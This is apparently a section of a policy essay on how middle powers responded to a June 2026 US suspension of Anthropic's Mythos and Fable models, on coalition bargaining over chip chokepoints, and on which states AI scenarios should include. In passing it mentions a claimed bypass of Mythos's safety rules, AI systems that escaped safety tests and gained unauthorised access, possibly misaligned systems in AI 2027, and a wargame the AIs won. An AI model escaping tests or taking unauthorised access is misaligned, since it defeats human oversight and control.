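### The suspension of June 2026

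At the start of that month, allies' access to American AI seemed to be improving. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Anthropic then released Mythos 5 and a more limited public version, Fable 5.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the Fable and Mythos models now needed an export licence. The requirement covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop*. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have got round Mythos's safety rules, and that the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the security concern,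 according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*.

Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The allies responded separately. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) describes their reactions around the G7 summit in Evian the following week. Britain asked for an exemption, and Washington refused. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that "we" would not buy models from American companies if "you can just flip the switch".

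In late June, the US government let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5 on a limited basis, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed a licence, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

There is little evidence that foreign pressure contributed to the reversal. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to extra safeguards. The official who spoke to Axios had said, before any ally protested, that the restrictions might be needed for only a few weeks. Britain's direct request failed, though we can't rule out some foreign influence because officials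 would have been reluctant to admit giving in to Macron.

Pressure from inside the United States is at least as plausible an explanation. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter arguing that the restrictions deprived cybersecurity defenders of their strongest tools. American customers had lost access along with everyone else. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and fewer Americans would have a reason to oppose it.

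### What a coalition could try to achieve

Middle powers could use the chokepoints they control in the chip supply chain as bargaining leverage. *Europe 2031* recommends that the Netherlands, Germany and France form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The coalition could demand access to frontier AI, or safer and more reliable models. It could also mediate between the United States and China, which *Europe 2031* suggests might become the middle powers' most important role.

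Winter-Levy expects chokepoints to be most valuable when AI improves quickly and the best models are far ahead of cheap alternatives. The United States would then have the motive and the means to restrict access, but it would hesitate to cut off a country whose products it needed. Chokepoints have some value in almost every future Winter-Levy considers, so a government can start looking for one before it knows how fast AI will improve.

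Frederike objects that the members of this coalition would also compete with each other. *Europe 2031* calls for Europe to have about 55 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2031, up from about 2 gigawatts today. Running that much continuously would take more electricity than Germany used in 2024, and Europe's partners would seek the same chips and capital. Frederike also argues that an American promise of access "is not a guarantee at all" if it holds only while Washington gives up nothing to keep it, and doubts that it would survive a shortage.

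Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a plan for middle powers based on offering help instead of making threats. The group argues that the United States needs help from countries such as Japan and the Netherlands to beat China to superintelligence. It says they should provide that help and in return insist on continued access to frontier AI and new military technology. The United States would need them much less after it had won, so they would be safer if they received the benefits in stages, while their help still mattered.

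Brookings opposes using chokepoints to apply pressure because this would invite a confrontation with Washington. It instead wants middle powers to keep a choice of suppliers. They would share large training runs, computing capacity and testing, and concentrate on AI for infrastructure such as hospitals, power grids, railways and ports. American platforms are less established there, and some buyers would reject a Chinese control system however cheap it was.

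Governments would create the market for these products by promising to buy them and opening their tenders to one another's companies. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. One per cent of that is €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the EU's planned "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres.

Brookings suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI models for robots and industry. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could still obstruct it. The wider plan would need several hundred billion dollars, but Brookings thinks the most plausible European and national funding sources could provide only tens of billions.

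Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, proposes small partnerships whose members each contribute a different strength. For example, French, Israeli, Swedish and American companies specialise in different parts of the supply chain for optical components. Liu, who works at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, calls the goal "balanced interdependence", in which no member has much more leverage than the rest. This should make the partners less likely to coerce one another. It is less clear how such a partnership would have helped in June, when Washington could stop access to a finished model by sending a letter.

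Other governments are more concerned about what the models might do. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, joined by the European Commission, issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They want mandatory tests before release and outside experts with enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to consider a new body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI reaches agreed thresholds.

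The call does not propose a ban on superintelligence, though a body of this kind could become the place to negotiate one. It also contains no penalty for a country that refuses. Suppliers could add one by withholding chip-making equipment from any country that tried to build superintelligence. This would use their leverage to slow frontier AI, whereas the coalition in *Europe 2031* would use it mainly to obtain frontier AI. A government would struggle to make both demands with the same threat.

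### Why a coalition might fall apart

Suppose three states make interchangeable equipment for chip factories, so Washington needs only one of them to keep selling. They consider withholding the equipment until Washington guarantees them access to frontier models. The guarantee is worth 10 to each state, and withholding costs each of them 4 in lost sales and American retaliation.

| What happens | Pay-off to a state that withholds | Pay-off to a state that keeps selling |
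|---|---|---|
| All three withhold | 10 − 4 = 6 | – |
| One or two withhold | −4 | 0 |
| None withholds | – | 0 |

Each of the three states would gain 6 if all withheld, but a state that withholds while another keeps selling loses 4. If each of the other two withholds with probability *p*, independently, the expected gain from withholding is 6*p*² − 4(1 − *p*²), or 10*p*² − 4, which is positive only if *p* is above about 63 per cent. *Europe 2031* names eight countries for its coalition. With the same payoffs, if all eight had to withhold for the threat to work, each would need to be about 88 per cent sure that any given other member would withhold.

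Washington can make cooperation harder by offering one state a separate deal worth 7 to keep selling. That state prefers 7 to 6, and the other two would lose 4 each by withholding without it. If they expect it to take the deal, they won't withhold either. Washington then avoids giving the three states a guarantee worth 30 in total, and might withdraw the separate deal once the coalition has collapsed.

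A coalition can discourage members from leaving by withdrawing shared benefits from those that do. If those benefits were worth 3, a separate deal would be worth only 4 to a departing state, and it would do better to stay. Brookings proposes rules of this kind, under which members keep their access to subsidised computing and one another's public contracts only while they contribute. Washington could still persuade a state to leave by offering more than 9. If the coalition could carry out its threat even after one departure, Washington would have to persuade at least two states, which would be harder. But each member might then leave the withholding to the others.

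Britain asked for an exemption in June, within a week of the American order, which was close to seeking a separate deal. The EU joined Pax Silica later that month, despite France's initial opposition. Both decisions were understandable, but neither made a joint response more likely.

A country that threatens to restrict trade can also lose more than a few sales. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, and Liu notes that South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. Carrying out Macron's threat not to buy American models would hurt French companies if the alternatives were much worse. Better alternatives would make the threat more credible, so Brookings' plan could strengthen a bargaining coalition, even though Brookings does not want a coalition that uses chokepoints as pressure.

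Brookings expects Washington to react even to the milder plan that Brookings proposes, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences or using security ties to discourage countries from taking part. The State Department's draft letter on choosing a side does not name China, so its warning could also apply to a coalition of American allies.

Middle powers also disagree about what to ask for. Germany, Australia, Spain and Singapore signed the September call, but Britain, France and Japan did not. Those three signed a declaration in Paris in November, but Germany did not. The Paris declaration is less demanding because it does not call for mandatory testing before release or a new international body.

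In March, Chatham House (2026) argued that the political economy of AI makes global coordination close to impossible, and that governments should prepare to act after a crisis. The events of 2026 give this some support. The September call mentions AI systems that escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems, so such incidents probably did more to prompt it than the June cut-off did. But even after several of them, governments agreed only on statements.

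### Britain's plan for the G20

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an agreement that includes the two leading powers. On 30 November 2026, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would call for human intervention in AI systems, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI* (2026).

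Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of both the United States and China. Both are already members, so Britain would not have to build a coalition first and persuade them to join later. But the G20 works by consensus, so either could insist on a weaker text.

Two months earlier, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to advance cooperation among middle powers, which increasingly see the need for it. Britain has expertise to offer. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos in April and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, which attracted interest from other governments.

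Britain has less legal power than the EU, which can order a developer to hand over information. Britain also plans to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Burnham will therefore ask other governments to accept safeguards that Britain has not yet put into its own law.

A middle-power coalition could still help the Manchester Compact. If the coalition agreed on a text before the summit, Washington and Beijing would have to accept it or object to specific safeguards in front of the others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was negotiated in the opposite order, with the superpowers drafting first.

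### Rachman's objection

The columnist Gideon Rachman is sceptical of efforts by middle powers to act together. *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. The column followed a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November between the American, Chinese and Russian presidents, which Rachman calls "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling".

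Dependence is a serious problem for a supplier coalition because Washington can retaliate outside AI. A country that relies on American troops might lose 12 by withholding equipment, not the 4 in the example above. It would then be 2 worse off overall even if the coalition held together and won the guarantee. Better coalition rules would not solve this, although countries that need less American protection could compensate the more exposed ones.

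Some commentators, writing before Rachman's column, saw the great powers as less dominant than this suggests. The Atlantic Council's *In Shenzhen, weakened giants navigate a dangerous, disorderly world* (2026) suggested on the eve of the summit that the three leaders' weakness might matter more than their strength. In an interview by Puel (2026), *Pourquoi Shenzhen ce n'est pas un second Yalta*, the historian Margaret MacMillan rejects the comparison with Yalta, the 1945 conference where Allied leaders discussed the future of Europe. If the great powers can't settle the world's affairs among themselves, others have more room to act. But a power can be weak in diplomacy and still control the best AI models, as the June order showed.

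Ian Bremmer, who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that growing dependence is a reason for middle powers to act quickly. Bremmer (2026) warns that if they don't, the United States and China will make bilateral deals on infrastructure, digital systems and security across the developing world that will be hard to undo. This reply is persuasive for countries that still have something to bargain with, such as the Netherlands, but offers less to those that have already signed such deals.

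The former British foreign secretary William Hague (2026) endorses Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's idea of building coalitions issue by issue, among countries with enough in common to act. Members of such a coalition could share AI test results without first agreeing on trade or defence. This approach avoids much of Rachman's objection, but mainly because it is less ambitious. Sharing test results puts little pressure on Washington or Beijing.

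### What coalitions had done by December 2026

The most developed form of cooperation is technical. Ten founding members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States, launched a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, according to CEPA, an American think tank. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) points out that this network was not built for political action. The paper recommends adding cross-border rapid-response teams and emergency channels for talks in countries such as Switzerland and Singapore.

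The most detailed political agreement is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed it on 9 November. The United States, China and Google did not.

The developers promised to have ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. That would cover a system like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a joint system for reporting incidents would help.

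| Joint action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cooperation on testing AI | Under way since 2024, with the United States as a member |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Published in September, with no means of enforcement |
| Paris Declaration | Signed in November, with most of the work still to come |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 |
| Joint purchasing of AI | Proposed by Brookings |
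| Withholding chip-making equipment to secure access | A proposal, with no sign of a joint attempt |

A Brookings comparison of two European projects offers a useful standard for judging these efforts. Airbus had a company responsible for delivering aircraft, its own money and customers who placed binding orders. Gaia-X, an attempt to build a European cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party had to deliver. Years of work never produced a competitor to the large American cloud companies.

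The Paris Declaration is closer to Gaia-X so far, since it has no budget and makes no one responsible for delivering its promises. But it will be easy to check whether the signatories keep their promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their AI evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository.

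## What changes in a scenario when other states are added

Suppose a writer adds the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, India and the UAE to a scenario about the United States and China. Each added state can side with the United States, with China, or with neither, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations. If the original scenario had two endings, as *AI 2027* does, the writer would have 486 cases to consider before deciding when each government acts. Adding a sixth state would triple the 243 combinations to 729.

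Nobody is going to write 243 stories, so the writer needs a rule for whom to include.

### A rule for choosing the cast

One workable rule is to include a state only if it has a plausible move that sends the story down a different branch, in time, and that neither leading power can cancel. The rule has four conditions:

- **The move is plausible.** The government has the legal power to make it, a reason to want it, and the ability to bear the retaliation.
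- **It changes the branch.** Washington or Beijing then chooses differently, or the same choice leads somewhere else. It isn't enough for the state itself to end up better or worse off.
- **It works in time.** The effect arrives before the story has passed the branch.
- **Neither leading power can cancel it.** Threats, payments and substitutes would all fail or come too late.

The rule doesn't require a state to have any AI of its own. Iran, which could attack data centres in the Gulf, might pass.

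### Four moves in a two-state plot

We can test the rule on a plot like that of *AI 2027*. China steals an American company's best model. Eight months later, the company has to decide whether to keep using a new system that may be misaligned. The American and Chinese governments then negotiate a limit on AI, which may or may not be signed or hold. In a slower version, the same events happen in the same order, but five years pass between the theft and the company's decision.

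| Move | Branch it could change | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dutch stop servicing chip-making machines in China | Whether China keeps up | Too late, unless Beijing reacts to the announcement | Passes |
| A Gulf state offers compute to a laboratory under limits | Whether the limit holds | Too small to win a race, but could break an agreement | Passes if Washington lets the laboratory go |
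| The EU bans the company's products | Whether the company slows down | Fails | Doubtful |
| India refuses to join the agreement | Whether the limit is signed and holds | Probably fails | Passes |

If ASML's engineers left China, the factories that make Huawei's chips would fail gradually, and chips already in data centres would keep working. Suppose the factories would otherwise add 4 per cent of China's original stock of AI chips each month, but their output falls steadily to zero over the year after the engineers leave. After eight months, China would have 8 per cent fewer chips than if the engineers had stayed, which would hardly matter to a country that was already far behind and had just stolen the leader's model. After five years, it would have about 64 per cent fewer.

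China could use independent engineers and second-hand parts to reduce the effects of the Dutch halt, but it probably couldn't eliminate them, and the United States wouldn't want to. If the Dutch stopped only because the United States forced them to, however, the writer could treat the halt as an American decision and leave the Dutch out. The Netherlands belongs in the scenario as a separate actor because it might refuse or demand something in return. Its announcement could also have an effect long before the machines broke down. Chinese leaders who expected to fall further behind might blockade Taiwan or accept American terms within weeks, which would change even the fast version of the scenario.

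The Gulf move comes after the United States has limited training at home. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that how quickly a data centre can get power matters more than energy costs or tax incentives, so a finished site is far more useful to a laboratory than a promised one. In Abu Dhabi, 200 MW is finished. A laboratory with a fifth of the roughly 30,000 MW that existed worldwide at the start of 2026 would have 6,000 MW, so the Abu Dhabi site would replace a thirtieth of its capacity. That wouldn't win a race, but 200 MW could power about 140,000 H100s, and if no inspector could visit them, Beijing might conclude that the limit was a sham. Washington could prevent the move by ordering the American company to stay at home. The Gulf state therefore matters most when Washington is divided or secretly approves, and the scenario's writer would have to show that too.

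An EU ban fails in the fast version because European cases take years and the dangerous system isn't on sale. A ban is also unlikely to change the committee's 6–4 vote in *AI 2027*. One changed vote would produce a tie, but losing European customers probably wouldn't sway someone willing to keep using a possibly rogue AI. Over five years, the EU could finish a case, and the company might accept stricter tests to get back into the market and so discover the misalignment earlier. Even then, the ban's effect is doubtful because Washington could threaten tariffs in reply. A formal demand for information would work better. A writer should try several moves for a state before leaving it out, because the first one considered may not be the state's best.

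*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. If India stayed out, its public pool of about 38,000 chips would at first be far too small to train a frontier model. But suppose a dangerous model needs a million chips when the agreement begins. If better methods reduce that number threefold a year, India's pool would be large enough after about three years. At sixtyfold a year, the highest estimate Barnett gives, it would be large enough in less than ten months. The two leading powers could stop India from buying more chips, but they couldn't remove the ones it has without force. India's refusal could also matter immediately, because China might not sign if its neighbour and rival stayed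 out.

Faster AI progress has two opposite effects on how many states a scenario needs to include. It leaves other governments less time to act, but it also lowers the amount of compute one of them would need to break an agreement. A limit on AI lengthens the period the scenario covers, which gives more states time to affect the outcome. *AI 2040*, in which superintelligence is delayed by ten years, should therefore need to include more states than *AI 2027*, yet the same two governments make the decisions in both.

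*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the *AI 2040* plan as an agreement that begins with the United States and China and eventually includes every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. New American data centres would go in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival power could destroy them without starting a world war. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats the host countries as convenient locations rather than sovereign actors. Canada would have a good claim to join the agreement under its inclusion rule. If Canada refused to host the data centres, the agreement would lose one of its main safeguards.

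The rule makes the writing manageable. In the slow version, the Netherlands, a Gulf state and India pass. With two options each, they produce eight combinations instead of 243, and since each state matters mainly at one branch, a main story with three variants might be enough. But the rule can miss states that matter only together. Japanese engineers also maintain machines in Chinese factories, so a Dutch halt would do more damage if Japan joined it. A writer can't test all 26 groups of two or more that five states can form, but can at least check groups of states that supply similar things.

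### How scenario grids handle the combinations

CFG faced a similar problem when it wrote its five futures. According to its account of the method, the team listed 25 factors that could affect AI and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team then ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, ruling out an arms race without automated AI research removed 128 combinations. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories.

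A writer could treat countries the same way, for instance by ruling out every combination in which Taiwan sides with China voluntarily. But this works only if the grid includes questions about those countries. Two of CFG's nine questions concern the American lead over China and the rivalry between the two. A third is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have signed a binding agreement. None is about what any other single government does. CFG's original 25 factors included a disruption of Taiwan's chip exports, but CFG left it out of the nine because it saw it as a cause of other factors.

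CFG then showed its drafts to outside experts, whose feedback broadened the story more than the previous step had. The team had assumed an arms race would end in acute conflict. Some experts thought a lasting multipolar standoff was also plausible, so CFG wrote both endings.

Some scenario grids deliberately leave out a government. The UK government's scenarios assume no policy intervention from Britain because British officials are meant to take Britain's part and use the scenarios to try out policies.

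### What happened when people played the other states

Tabletop exercises handle many actors by giving each to a different person, so the writer doesn't have to invent everyone's reactions. The best-documented example is Intelligence Rising. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. Each turn, every team devises up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible technologies, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

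In earlier, free-form versions of the game, the facilitators also tried other teams. Teams that neither did advanced AI research nor had authority over it had very few moves and tended not to affect the outcome much. This is the most direct evidence for including only a few actors, but it is weak. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention it in a footnote and don't say how many games it is based on or whether any of the extra teams controlled a chokepoint. They also designed the game and judged the moves themselves. They think a larger wargame with many more actors would be worth running.

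Taiwan came up often in the 43 games but usually didn't decide the outcome. In around a third of the most recent games, China's need for compute led it to invade Taiwan and take over TSMC's factories. Chip shortages slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the world less stable. The standard game has no Taiwanese team, so nobody could threaten to disable the factories before an invasion, or ask Washington for something in return for keeping them running.

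The AI Futures Project's exercise has more roles. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a game with about a dozen players, in which each 30-minute round represents a few months. One person played the US President and another played the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI, whose values depended on a dice roll.

The results of two other runs favour the two-power position, though they also show its limits. In one, the United States proposed a pause, and China couldn't get even economic partners such as Brazil to support its counter-proposal because they were afraid to oppose Washington. In the other, which had a player for Europe, a cautious Chinese government wanted a pause but had little to offer an American government that didn't want one, and the AI systems won easily. Missile strikes in that game destroyed much of the world's compute, which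 made Taiwan much more important. If the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan makes 5 a month, a month's production adds 5 per cent to the stock, but if strikes leave only 20 units, it adds 25 per cent. A writer should therefore apply the inclusion rule again after any large shock.

RAND's exercises often have only one government making decisions. In the "Day After AGI" series, players act as a RAND version of the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which these players learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach human-level AI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have achieved this and asks for government support. The script sets China's actions, and nobody plays its leaders. Girven counts 52 runs of nine such scenarios in about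 a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the total number of its games in the hundreds.

RAND has also run exercises with officials from smaller powers. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, held one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Between fifteen and twenty senior officials played the national cabinet in a scenario where criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the cabinet lost its leverage over the first developer.

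Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis. This bears on the third condition of the inclusion rule, since a government can have a useful move and still not recognise in time that it should make it. The officials also wanted international cooperation but found negotiations too slow to help. Each country had its own exercise, so the three cabinets couldn't react to one another, and the results don't show whether they would have done better together.

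### Starting from the smaller state

A government outside the two leading powers may care less about whether it can change the outcome than about which policies would help it in every scenario. CFG looked for policies that would help Europe in all five of its scenarios. Evaluators scored more than forty options for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, then picked their top ten. CFG kept twenty, and flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious risks in particular scenarios.

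A unified European capital market is one of the policies that held up across CFG's five futures. CFG considers it critical if a few companies dominate or the United States and China race, because access to money then determines who can compete. If AI progress stalls, it is less urgent but still useful. A partnership with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India also held up. European officials can start on either policy without first settling whether Europe will be a power or a bystander. However, CFG wrote the five futures itself, so a policy could look robust and still fail in a future it didn't consider.

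*AI in U.S.-China Rivalry* (Colmenarez, 2025) presents scenarios of military competition between the United States and China up to 2050, and recommends security policies for small states with little geopolitical influence. These states decide how to respond to conditions that the two powers create. Such a state would fail the inclusion rule because nothing it does changes the larger contest, but its own defence ministry needs scenarios that include it. The rule therefore suits only scenarios about how the contest between the leading powers ends.

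### Whether a larger cast improves a forecast

The main objection to adding states is that every extra event makes the whole story less likely. Suppose a two-state story has a 10 per cent chance of coming true, and the writer adds five foreign decisions, each 60 per cent likely given everything before it. The full story then has a chance of 10 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.8 per cent. But readers may find the longer story more convincing because it is easier to imagine. The AI Futures Project thinks anchoring on one detailed scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of the scenario method.

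This is a good reason not to treat a long story as a prediction. But forecasters usually care about the probability of an outcome rather than of one exact path to it, and leaving a state out of that estimate is also an assumption. Suppose the United States has a 70 per cent chance of keeping its lead if the Dutch comply with American controls and a 50 per cent chance if they don't, and the Dutch have a 60 per cent chance of complying. The overall chance that the United States keeps its lead is then 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50, or 62 per cent. A writer who leaves out the Dutch, and so assumes they comply, will overestimate it at 70 per cent.

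Adding the Dutch could introduce a new error, since the writer has to guess how likely they are to comply. In this example, though, any guess above 20 per cent gives a better answer than assuming they are certain to comply. If their decision changed the American chances only from 70 to 68 per cent, leaving them out would change the estimate by less than one percentage point, and the writer could reasonably do so to save space.

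The AI Futures Project's test for a scenario is whether every actor in it is following its incentives. This supports including states whose choices matter, because a writer can't apply the test to a government whose options nobody has listed. A reader's comment on the project's blog makes a similar point, that every scenario rests on an unstated assumption about which actors will "comply without enforcement". Friedman applies this to *AI 2040*, where the claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy" assumes that a whole set of political conflicts won't arise.

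A writer who models only two powers can partly account for other states by including them in the probability that an agreement fails. According to Friedman, the analysis behind *AI 2040* estimates a chance of about 48 per cent that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Such a figure can include the risk of trouble from third countries without describing it, but an official can't use it to work out which government to worry about.

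There is no good record yet of which kind of scenario forecasts better. Many scenarios were never meant to be scored. CFG considered assigning probabilities to its futures but decided against it, and Girven describes the goal of RAND's games as preparedness rather than prediction. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends scenarios because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably.

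The few possible checks give mixed results. *AI 2027* gave China about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 10 per cent of what the world has acquired since 2022, but its account of 2026 does not include Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf. *Europe 2031* has the United States rationing AI by country in 2029, and Washington briefly cut off foreign access to two models in the month the scenario appeared. That suggests the writers understood the danger, but it is too early to score their forecast. The outcomes of Abdelwahed and colleagues' six-country program included three real wars, but these were already known when the results appeared, and there was no two-country version for comparison.

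A fair test would ask two groups of writers, one assuming two powers and the other assuming many, to give probabilities for the same events in advance. Their forecasts could be compared using the Brier score, a standard measure that squares the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. For example, the groups could estimate the chance that, if the MATCH Act passes, ASML will still be servicing advanced Chinese factories after the deadline. Estimates of 10 per cent from the two-power group and 40 per cent from the many-power group would score 0.81 and 0.36 if the servicing continues, and 0.01 and 0.16 if it stops. One question would prove very little, but a few dozen about different countries could show whether including the extra states improved the forecasts.
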